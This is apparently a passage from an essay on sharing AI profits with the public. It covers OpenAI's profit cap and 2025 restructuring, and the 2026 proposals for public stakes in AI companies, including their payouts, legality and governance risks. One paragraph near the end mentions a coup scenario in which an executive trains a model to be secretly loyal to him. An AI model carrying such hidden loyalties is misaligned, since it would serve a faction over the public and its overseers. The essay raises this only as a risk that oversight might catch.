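Renegotiation is harder to prevent. The company would sign the contract with a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. The distributor could sue if the company didn't pay, but it could also agree to easier terms, and a court could then no longer enforce the original ones. Protection against renegotiation therefore depends heavily on who runs the distributor.

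### Sharing across countries

O'Keefe and colleagues start from a worldwide scheme, unlike Alaska's dividend, which goes to Alaskans, or Norway's oil money, which pays for Norwegian services. Poor countries have often developed by offering low-wage factory labour, and AI could remove that option. A garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to machines owned in California could not vote there and would probably benefit little from its taxes.

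How much each person gets depends heavily on the distribution rule. If the distributor divided $250.8 billion equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $31 a year. If it gave every United Nations member state an equal share, each would get $1.3 billion, which is about 90 cents for each Indian and $130,000 for each of Tuvalu's 10,000 or so people. If it gave everything to the poorest tenth of the world's people, each would get about $300. That could matter a great deal to them, but it would not help an American who had lost a salary.

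O'Keefe and colleagues leave this choice open. They suggest people might elect some of the distributor's managers, or have the right to sue them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, has been researching a related "Windfall Trust", a fund in which everyone on earth would own a share.

A precedent in their report shows why recipients need rights. Union Minière, a company mining uranium in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The company and the governor were free to make these decisions themselves, and the Congolese had no claim against either.

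### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computers and staff, more than it expected donors to give. So it created a company, controlled by the charity, that could pay investors and employees up to a limit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. The charity would own any returns above the caps.

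OpenAI (2019) said the aim was for most of the value it created to benefit everyone. It expected success to produce "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

Outsiders couldn't calculate how much OpenAI might owe its investors, so they couldn't tell when the public's share would begin. OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor, and told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was not part of the first round, which had a cap of 100 times the investment. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". By 2023 a rule change had allowed the first investors' cap to rise over time. OpenAI had also warned in its 2019 announcement that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

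### How ordinary shares replaced the cap

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the charity's control of the company. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, charities and former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Both officials had been reviewing it, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control. But the revised plan removed the profit caps, as a follow-up to Not for Private Gain pointed out.

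OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to the profits above the caps and received ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26 per cent, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to acquire more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant preserves some claim on extreme success, but OpenAI's description doesn't include the number of shares the foundation would get.

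An attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's conditions let the foundation appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model.

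The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds regular meetings with OpenAI and 21 days' notice of certain major changes, such as a change of control or a new mission. A San Francisco court would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

These conditions mostly concern control. They don't limit what investors can earn, and they don't require the foundation to keep its shares or to give away any particular amount.

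### Whether the public got a good deal

Critics argue that the public lost its claim to the largest gains. Before the change, by Not for Private Gain's account, the charity had about 2 per cent of the equity and a right to all profits above the caps. Suppose the caps let everyone else take $1 trillion in total. The charity's share would then depend on how much the company eventually paid out:

| Total paid to all owners | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share at 26 per cent |
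|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $1 trillion figure is hypothetical, and the table leaves out the warrant and any new shares that would reduce the foundation's percentage. On these figures, the ordinary shares are worth more to the foundation until total payouts reach about $1.35 trillion, after which the caps are worth more by a widening margin. The public therefore gave up the most in the situation the cap was meant for, in which one company earns so much that everyone else needs a share.

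OpenAI replies that the capped company might never have made such large profits. Its lawyers wrote in a letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure, and that the money OpenAI did raise was conditional on changing it. Meanwhile, Meta and Google were planning to spend $65 billion and $75 billion on AI that year. If OpenAI fell behind, the charity would own a right to profits that never came. In the table's last row, the charity would do better with ordinary shares only if the cap reduced total payouts from $10 trillion to less than $3.6 trillion.

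It is hard to tell how much the cap deterred investors. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* notes that Bloomberg described OpenAI's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since some investors may have refused while others offered more than enough. The condition attached to the money is better evidence that investors disliked the structure, but OpenAI might still have raised enough on other terms.

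Timing is a stronger point in OpenAI's favour. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) wrote that the foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, it might have had to wait until investors had taken their full returns, and people could lose their jobs long before then. The foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health and for protection against the risks of AI, but people who lose their jobs to AI have no right to any of that money.

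Critics also doubt that the foundation controls the company in practice. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The charity's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he soon returned after almost all employees backed him. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

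### What changed in 2026

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued it, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. NPR reported that a victory could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to give the foundation up to $150 billion. In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune (2026). Neither decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The Daily Journal reported that Musk had argued the breach was complete only when Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps, whereas OpenAI's lawyers wrote in 2025 that the capped company was still in place. A promise that changes in stages is difficult to sue over because the parties can dispute when it was broken.

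*OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (Business Today, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed in June to sell shares to the public. The foundation appoints the company's directors through a special class of shares, separate from its 26 per cent financial stake. Bracy points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the foundation could therefore sell that whole stake and stay in control. Her coalition asked the US financial regulator to make OpenAI disclose such risks to investors. California's attorney general confirmed to the coalition that his office was investigating OpenAI.

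The foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring valued its shares and rights to shares at $167 billion at the end of 2025. That made it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. This ratio is a little unfair, because the foundation had owned its new shares for only two months and had started the year with $14 million. But if it followed Norway's 3 per cent rule, it would spend about $5 billion a year, and the attorneys general's conditions don't require it to do so.

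### Making a promise harder to undo

OpenAI's profit cap had the same commitment problem as nineteenth-century elites' promises to share their wealth while keeping power. In 2019 the promise cost little and helped OpenAI raise money without abandoning its mission. By October 2025 the company was worth about $500 billion. If we ignore later share issues, anyone who had invested at a valuation below $5 billion had already made 100 times their money on paper, so the cap was close to reducing their payouts.

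The charity gave up its right to the extra profits in exchange for valuable shares, and independent advisers reviewed the terms, so OpenAI didn't simply break its promise. But the charity also controlled the company that would owe those profits, and Altman sat on the charity's board while running the company. The attorneys general were the only participants who represented everyone else, and they accepted the exchange.

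An independent distributor would have been harder to persuade. The company should have no say in choosing the distributor's directors, and any change to the contract could require the consent of several recipients in different countries. Letting individual beneficiaries sue would also help, provided that the time limit started only when they could have discovered the breach.

A company could also hand over property at the start instead of promising payments later. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving a charity bonds that turn into shares if the company earns windfall profits. The company couldn't cancel the bonds without the holder's consent, but it might still reduce their value by issuing more shares. The holder could also sell the bonds too early, so the contract would need to restrict both share issues and sales.

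Supervision by a public official is weaker than it looks. California's agreement can end only if both parties consent, but a future attorney general might agree to end it. Twenty-one days is also very little time to examine the sale of one of the world's most valuable companies. The foundation's board can even give up its special shares without permission, since the agreement requires only notice.

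A tax or public stake created by law would bind even companies that never promised anything, and no company could negotiate it away with its own foundation. OpenAI has itself proposed a public wealth fund. But legislators answer to voters at home, who have little reason to send the money abroad. This legal form, though the hardest for a company to escape, may therefore be the least likely to help the garment worker in Bangladesh.

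## The 2026 proposals for a public stake in AI companies

In 2026 a left-wing senator, a Republican president and two leading AI companies discussed creating a public stake in the AI industry. Their plans ranged from 5 to 50 per cent of the companies' shares, and differed over whether a government fund or individual citizens should own them.

### Four designs

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April. It would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens, according to Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI left open who would supply the fund's first assets. It called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported a more specific offer, in which every leading American AI developer would give 5 per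 cent of its shares to a common fund modelled on Alaska's. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's contribution would be worth more than $40 billion at its valuation of $852 billion.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed a stake ten times as large. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June, would make each large AI company give half its shares to a federal fund.

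President Trump said in June that the public could become "a partner" of the AI companies, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), but his administration has not published a plan. The administration has bought shares in other industries. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists an $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel and stakes in several quantum computing companies.

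Dario Amodei mentions universal capital accounts in one sentence of his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and his company's economic framework, Anthropic (2026), gives the details. The federal government already opens investment accounts for newborn children, but these can hold only index funds. Anthropic proposes letting the accounts hold shares in AI companies and extending them to young adults, to workers whose jobs AI threatens, and eventually to every working-age adult.

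| Proposal | Who pays | Who owns the shares | Who votes them | Who receives money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fund | Leading AI developers, with 5 per cent of their shares | A public fund | Left open | Citizens |
| Sanders's bill | Large AI companies, with 50 per cent of their shares | A federal fund | Seven commissioners | Everyone, through payments or services |
| The administration's talks | Undecided | The government or the public | Undecided | Undecided |
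| Anthropic's accounts | The government, perhaps with shares from AI companies | Each account holder | Left open | Account holders, when they withdraw |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. OpenAI's offer was still very preliminary in July, and Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join. Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it, but Trump could veto it. Trump ruled out nationalising the AI companies in an interview that TIME published on 1 October. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and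 Anthropic*).

TIME also told Trump about polling in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres. Amodei thinks this hostility is largely an outlet for wider economic worries. If so, many people might welcome a share of the profits, but a question about data centres can't show whether they want the government to own half of an AI company. Answers to a question about government ownership would probably depend on whether the pollster mentioned a $1,000 payment or government seats on company boards.

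### How Sanders's bill would work

The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robots or very large AI models. A model counts as very large if training it took at least 10²⁵ operations. Because the test is based on sales rather than profits, it would include many companies that lose money, as the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) points out.

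Each company would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses. Amazon, for example, could not keep its AI data centres and its online shop in one company. The AI company would then issue new shares to the government until the government held half. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million, and someone who had owned 10 per cent would own 5 per cent. The government would get half of every class of share, including any shares that give a founder extra votes.

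Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those votes could elect. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors they chose could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

The bill names OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of an AI wealth fund, which overstates Anthropic's support. Anthropic had published the idea in a collection of proposals that it said did not necessarily represent its own positions. Its June framework lists wealth funds among several measures for a future with extreme unemployment, none of which Anthropic is ready to advocate.

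### What the fund could pay

Fortune (2026) reports that Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices. The companies it covers must therefore be worth about $14 trillion. A half stake in OpenAI would contribute $426 billion, or 6 per cent of the fund, so much of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and the owners of data centres.

The bill would let Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year:

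$7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion

Dividing this among 340 million Americans gives about $1,030 each, which matches Sanders's promise of $1,000. But that would use all of the money, so any spending on the bill's other purposes, which include health care, education, housing and the environment, would reduce the payments.

The bill only authorises the spending, so Congress would also have to approve it every year. Americans would therefore have no firmer right to the money than Alaskans have to the dividend set by their state's formula.

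The payment would follow share prices closely, because the bill calculates the 5 per cent from the fund's average value over a single year.

| Share prices | Amount available | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Halve midway through the year | $262.5 billion | $770 |
| Halve before the year begins | $175 billion | $515 |

Averaging over five years, as Alaska does, would slow the fall. After four years at $7 trillion and one at $3.5 trillion, the average would be $6.3 trillion and the payment about $930. If prices stayed low, the payment would still fall to $515, but people would have several years to adjust.

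Finding the cash could be difficult even if prices held up. Many growing technology companies pay their shareholders little or nothing. Suppose the covered companies paid out 0.5 per cent of their value each year. The fund would receive $35 billion, enough for only about $100 per person. The bill does not force the commission to sell shares, so Congress might have to borrow the other $315 billion or raise it through taxes. If the commission did sell a twentieth of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall in ten years to

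50 per cent × 0.95¹⁰ = 30 per cent

The fund therefore can't both pay $1,030 a year and keep half the votes unless the companies pay out far more of their income. The commission could use its votes to press for this, but the companies would then have less to spend on research and data centres.

The other plans would pay much less at first. If OpenAI's 5 per cent offer applied to the same $14 trillion of companies, the fund would be worth $700 billion and could pay about $103 per person a year. Capital accounts would take time to grow. A newborn's account that started with $1,000 from the government and earned 5 per cent a year after inflation would hold about $2,400 when the child turned 18. A 45-year-old who received the same $1,000 and lost her job three years later would have about $1,160. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not support people who lose their jobs soon, and proposes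 longer unemployment insurance for them.

Altman's earlier idea would build up a much larger fund. Gardels recalls that Altman suggested making companies above a certain valuation pay an annual tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares. A fund that sold none of these shares would own 22 per cent of each company after ten years and 40 per cent after twenty. Altman's earlier idea was therefore closer to Sanders's bill than to OpenAI's 2026 offer.

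### Taking half of a company

A shareholder who loses half of an investment to a one-time tax in shares may see the tax as confiscation. Sanders answers that AI companies built their products from other people's books, art, journalism and computer code without paying for them. According to Thomson Reuters, he told the Senate that everyone should gain from the wealth AI creates because it draws on what people everywhere have learned and made.

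This is a reasonable argument for a public share in AI models, but it hardly applies to a company that makes chips or robots. It also doesn't explain why only Americans should benefit, since people all over the world wrote the material. The bill would transfer half the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares to a fund for Americans, although the foundation is a charity whose mission covers all of humanity. That would be about $111 billion if the foundation still owns about 26 per cent of OpenAI.

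Most of the loss would fall on rich people, because the richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of all shares, by Gardels's figure. People with no shares would gain from the first payment, but some ordinary savers would lose. Eight companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so a worker with $50,000 in a fund that tracks this index has more than $20,000 in those eight companies. If all their business counted as AI, she would lose over $10,000 and need about ten years of full payments to recover it. In practice she would lose less, because the bill taxes only the AI part of each company.

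The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax on AI activity rather than a taking, and Congress has broad powers to tax. But the Constitution requires a "direct" tax, such as a tax on land, to raise money from each state in proportion to its population, which would be unworkable for an industry concentrated in a few states. Companies could argue that a charge of half their shares is really a direct tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Congress may tax what people own, as opposed to what they earn. A stake that companies sold or gave voluntarily would avoid most of these problems.

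The Trump administration bought its Intel shares under a law that subsidises chipmaking, but a deal with the AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

### Would investors stay away?

A tax on existing wealth can discourage future work if investors expect the government to repeat it, even though it can't discourage the work that produced that wealth. Sanders's bill would repeat it by requiring any new company that passed $200 million in sales to hand over half its shares. The owners of a start-up worth $10 billion would lose $5 billion when its sales passed that threshold, so the company would have a strong reason to stay just below it or move abroad.

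The bill would also tax companies whenever they sold new shares. For each share that a company issued to an investor or employee, it would have to give the government another one free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, of which private owners hold half. It raises $10 billion from new investors for a project that turns out to be worth exactly what it cost, so the company is now worth $110 billion. The new investors own $10 billion of this, and the government gets another $10 billion in free shares. The earlier owners divide the remaining $90 billion equally with the government, and the private ones are left with

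$90 billion ÷ 2 = $45 billion

Existing private shareholders would lose $5 billion on a $10 billion project that broke even. They would recover their $50 billion only if the project were worth $20 billion, twice its cost. Companies could borrow instead of issuing shares, but that is risky for those that don't yet make a profit. The government could fix this defect by paying for its half of any new shares or accepting a smaller percentage.

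Government ownership doesn't always deter investors. Among Chinese AI firms that received both public and private venture capital, 71 per cent got the government's money first, according to research that the Congressional Research Service cites. Private investors may have taken the government's investment as a sign that the firms were promising. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, less than a year after the American government bought a stake, although other chip companies also did well. But both governments put money into companies, whereas Sanders would take shares without paying. This evidence is more useful for judging the administration's approach than the bill.

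### Putting the public's money in one industry

A fund that owned only AI companies would expose the public to a crash. The Congressional Research Service compares the current AI investment boom with earlier manias for canals, railways and internet companies. In each, investors put too much money into a technology that did transform the economy, and prices later fell. American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and if the returns disappoint, the country could fall into recession. The fund would then pay people less just as many of them lost their jobs.

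AI shares might be good insurance against automation. If machines replaced most workers, the companies that owned the machines would probably become much more valuable, so a public fund holding their shares would pay the most when people most needed it. A diversified fund would protect people better against a crash in AI shares but might pay less in a fully automated economy.

The insurance works only if the fund owns the companies that end up with the profits. Competition might push down the price of AI so far that the hospitals, law firms and factories using it keep most of the gains. OpenAI's April plan allows for this because its fund would also hold shares in companies that use AI. Anthropic's accounts could mix AI shares with index funds. Sanders's fund would start with only AI companies.

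Buying shares at today's prices could also lose public money. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that the government would make a "giant taxpayer investment" in unprofitable companies shortly before they sold shares to the public. Five per cent of OpenAI would cost about $43 billion at the market price, and the company's present owners would benefit from such a large purchase. The public would take less risk by accepting the shares as a gift. Sanders's bill also forbids the commission from using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but a government whose voters depended on AI shares might well rescue one with other money.

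### A government that profits from the companies it regulates

OpenAI's offer became public before the government had decided when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in such decisions. The Decoder reports that the talks had gone on for more than a year, so OpenAI did not invent the idea to get its model approved. But the timing shows how a government stake and model approval could become linked.

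Suppose delaying a dangerous model would reduce its developer's value by $20 billion. A government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $1 billion, and one with a 50 per cent stake would lose $10 billion. Voters could lose money too. Under Sanders's bill, a safety rule that reduced AI share prices by a tenth would cost each American about $103 a year if Congress paid out all the available money.

A good reply is that the government already profits from every successful company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. This has not stopped it from regulating banks and drug companies, and a 5 per cent stake would add fairly little to its financial interest. The reply is less convincing for a 50 per cent stake, and it overlooks favouritism. When a customer moves from one profitable company to another, tax revenue may hardly change, but a government that owned shares in only one of them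 would have a reason to favour it. Requiring the same percentage stake from every AI company would reduce this problem, but it would not stop the government from protecting them all against new competitors.

The administration has reportedly already let Nvidia and AMD export certain chips after they agreed to give the government part of the proceeds. Officials are supposed to decide such cases based on whether the chips would endanger national security, and a payment gives them another reason to approve the exports. Trump told TIME that he opposed regulating AI because regulation could put companies out of business, and a profitable public stake in those companies would reinforce his opposition.

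To reduce the conflict of interest between owning AI companies and regulating them, the agency that tests AI models should not report to the officials who manage the shares, and it should publish its reasons when it approves or blocks a model. Sanders's commission would at least have public safety among its goals and would have to publish its votes every quarter. But Congress would still have a conflict of interest, because it writes safety laws and would also decide how to spend the fund's income.

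### Who would control the votes

Sanders wants the public to use its votes to stop harmful decisions. With exactly half the shares, the commission could block most proposals that need a shareholder majority, though it would need other shareholders' support to pass its own. The commission's seven members would have this power over every large AI company in the country, and the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* objects to this.

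The bill includes rules meant to keep the commission independent. The president would nominate the seven members from lists that congressional leaders supply, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and none of the seven could own shares in the companies or have worked for one in the previous two years. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

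The Supreme Court's ruling on the president's power to dismiss agency members may make that last protection worthless. A commission that voted half the shares in the AI industry would probably be at least as vulnerable as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which only advises and investigates. If the protection failed, a president could dismiss commissioners until the rest did what he wanted.

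The method of appointment also favours whoever is in power. Sanders's office promised "bipartisan names" in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the Speaker of the House the other three. They would have to consult senior members of both parties about five of the posts but would not have to follow their advice. A party that held the presidency and both chambers could therefore choose every commissioner, including three who did not formally belong to it. Commissioners would serve five-year terms that the bill does not stagger, so most of the first group could leave at about the same time.

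A president who controlled the commission could appoint sympathetic directors at several AI companies without breaking the law. Those directors might learn about unreleased models, choose a new chief executive or approve a model that favoured the governing party. Davidson and colleagues' coup scenario depends on a small group gaining this kind of access. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how competing companies behave in the market, but it does not specifically ban political use of their AI.

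Public directors could also make a coup harder. An independent director inside the company might discover that an executive was training a model to be secretly loyal to him, which an outside regulator could miss. Whether the directors are a safeguard or a danger therefore depends on who can appoint and dismiss them. The opposition could choose some of the directors, and the directors' terms could end in different years. The commission could also hold non-voting shares, which would pay the same dividend but would not provide the influence that Sanders wants.

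The U.S. government can influence an AI company without owning shares, as it showed when it used export controls against Anthropic. It can also demand a "golden share", which carries special rights such as a veto over major decisions. It received one in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving the company's sale to a Japanese competitor. These cases suggest that the size of the government's stake in a company is a poor measure of its control.

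### Taxing profits or capital

The same July Axios article quotes AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston's response to OpenAI's offer: "JUST. TAX. THEM." If a company eventually pays its owners $10 billion a year, the government can get $5 billion by owning half the shares or by taxing those payments at 50 per cent. A tax would not require the government to appoint any directors.

Sanders prefers shares because he thinks they are worth far more than the companies' current profits. OpenAI lost money in 2026, so a tax on its profits would have raised nothing, but investors still valued its shares at hundreds of billions of dollars. The government could sell some shares and spend the money before the companies made a profit, but it would lose this advantage if it kept the shares and waited for dividends.

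A tax on AI profits would also miss gains that went to other businesses. If AI became cheap, an insurance company might replace its staff with it and keep the savings, while the AI developer earned very little. A general tax on capital income would cover both companies, as well as landlords and electricity producers if the gains went to them. The government also would not have to decide which companies count as AI companies.

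Another reason to consider taxing capital is that governments tax work much more heavily, a point Anthropic's framework takes from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood's 2025 paper *Preserving Fiscal Stability in the Age of Transformative AI*. If AI moved income from workers to owners, governments would therefore collect a shrinking share of the economy, even as more people needed their help.

An example with invented tax rates shows the size of the problem. An economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners. The government taxes work at 30 per cent and capital at 15 per cent, and collects

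(60 × 0.30) + (40 × 0.15) = 24

Now suppose that AI doubles output to 200 but workers receive only 40 of it. The government collects

(40 × 0.30) + (160 × 0.15) = 36

The government has 50 per cent more revenue, but its share of the economy has fallen from 24 to 18 per cent. To restore the old share, it would need to raise the tax on capital from 15 to 22.5 per cent. A moderate tax increase could therefore do a lot if AI made the economy much larger. If output stayed at 100 and workers' share fell in the same way, revenue would drop from 24 to 18, and the government would have to either cut spending or restore revenue to 24 by taxing capital at 22.5 per cent.

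Capital is easier to move abroad than workers, and a high tax on it can discourage investment. Governments could also tax consumption or the use of AI. A charge on each token, the small unit of text that AI models process, would raise money even from a company that made no profit. But it would make AI more expensive for hospitals and schools, and companies could avoid some of it by designing models that used fewer tokens. Anthropic lists all these taxes as possibilities without choosing between them. It says it is willing to pay its fair share, but it would pay less under a broad tax on consumption than under a levy on AI companies.

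Taxes are also easier to reverse than ownership. A new Congress could cut the tax rate on capital with an ordinary majority, and wealthy owners would have a strong incentive to lobby for this. Congress could also stop the payments from Sanders's fund, but giving $7 trillion of public shares back to the companies would be harder to defend to voters.

### Income or power

Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes a sovereign wealth fund, in which the government owns the capital and distributes what it earns, from universal basic capital, in which people own the assets. Both systems could pay people the same amount, but a government that wanted to punish its critics or needed money could reduce payments from its own fund more easily than it could confiscate shares from individual accounts.

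This makes Anthropic's accounts more secure than an ordinary dividend, but they would give people little influence over the companies. If 340 million account holders divided 5 per cent of a company equally, each would have less than a billionth of the votes. They would need a representative to vote for them, and whoever chose the representative would hold the real power. People might also sell their shares when they needed money. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many soon sold them cheaply to richer buyers. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would stop someone who had lost her job from using her savings to retrain.

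OpenAI's 5 per cent fund would also mainly provide income, since other shareholders could easily outvote it. Of the four plans, only Sanders's would provide enough shareholder votes to change how companies develop AI. But commissioners would cast those votes, and most citizens could influence them only by electing a different president or Senate. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Those benefits would depend on elections remaining fair, which a public stake can't guarantee.

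The payments might also make people less willing to resist. The Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* suggests that temporary income support may dampen the political backlash against AI, and that capital accounts would let the typical voter benefit as a stakeholder. Dampening the backlash would be welcome if the backlash threatened a technology that was making most people better off. But people who fear losing their jobs can still strike and vote for candidates who promise to regulate AI companies, and $1,030 a year would be little compensation for giving that up.
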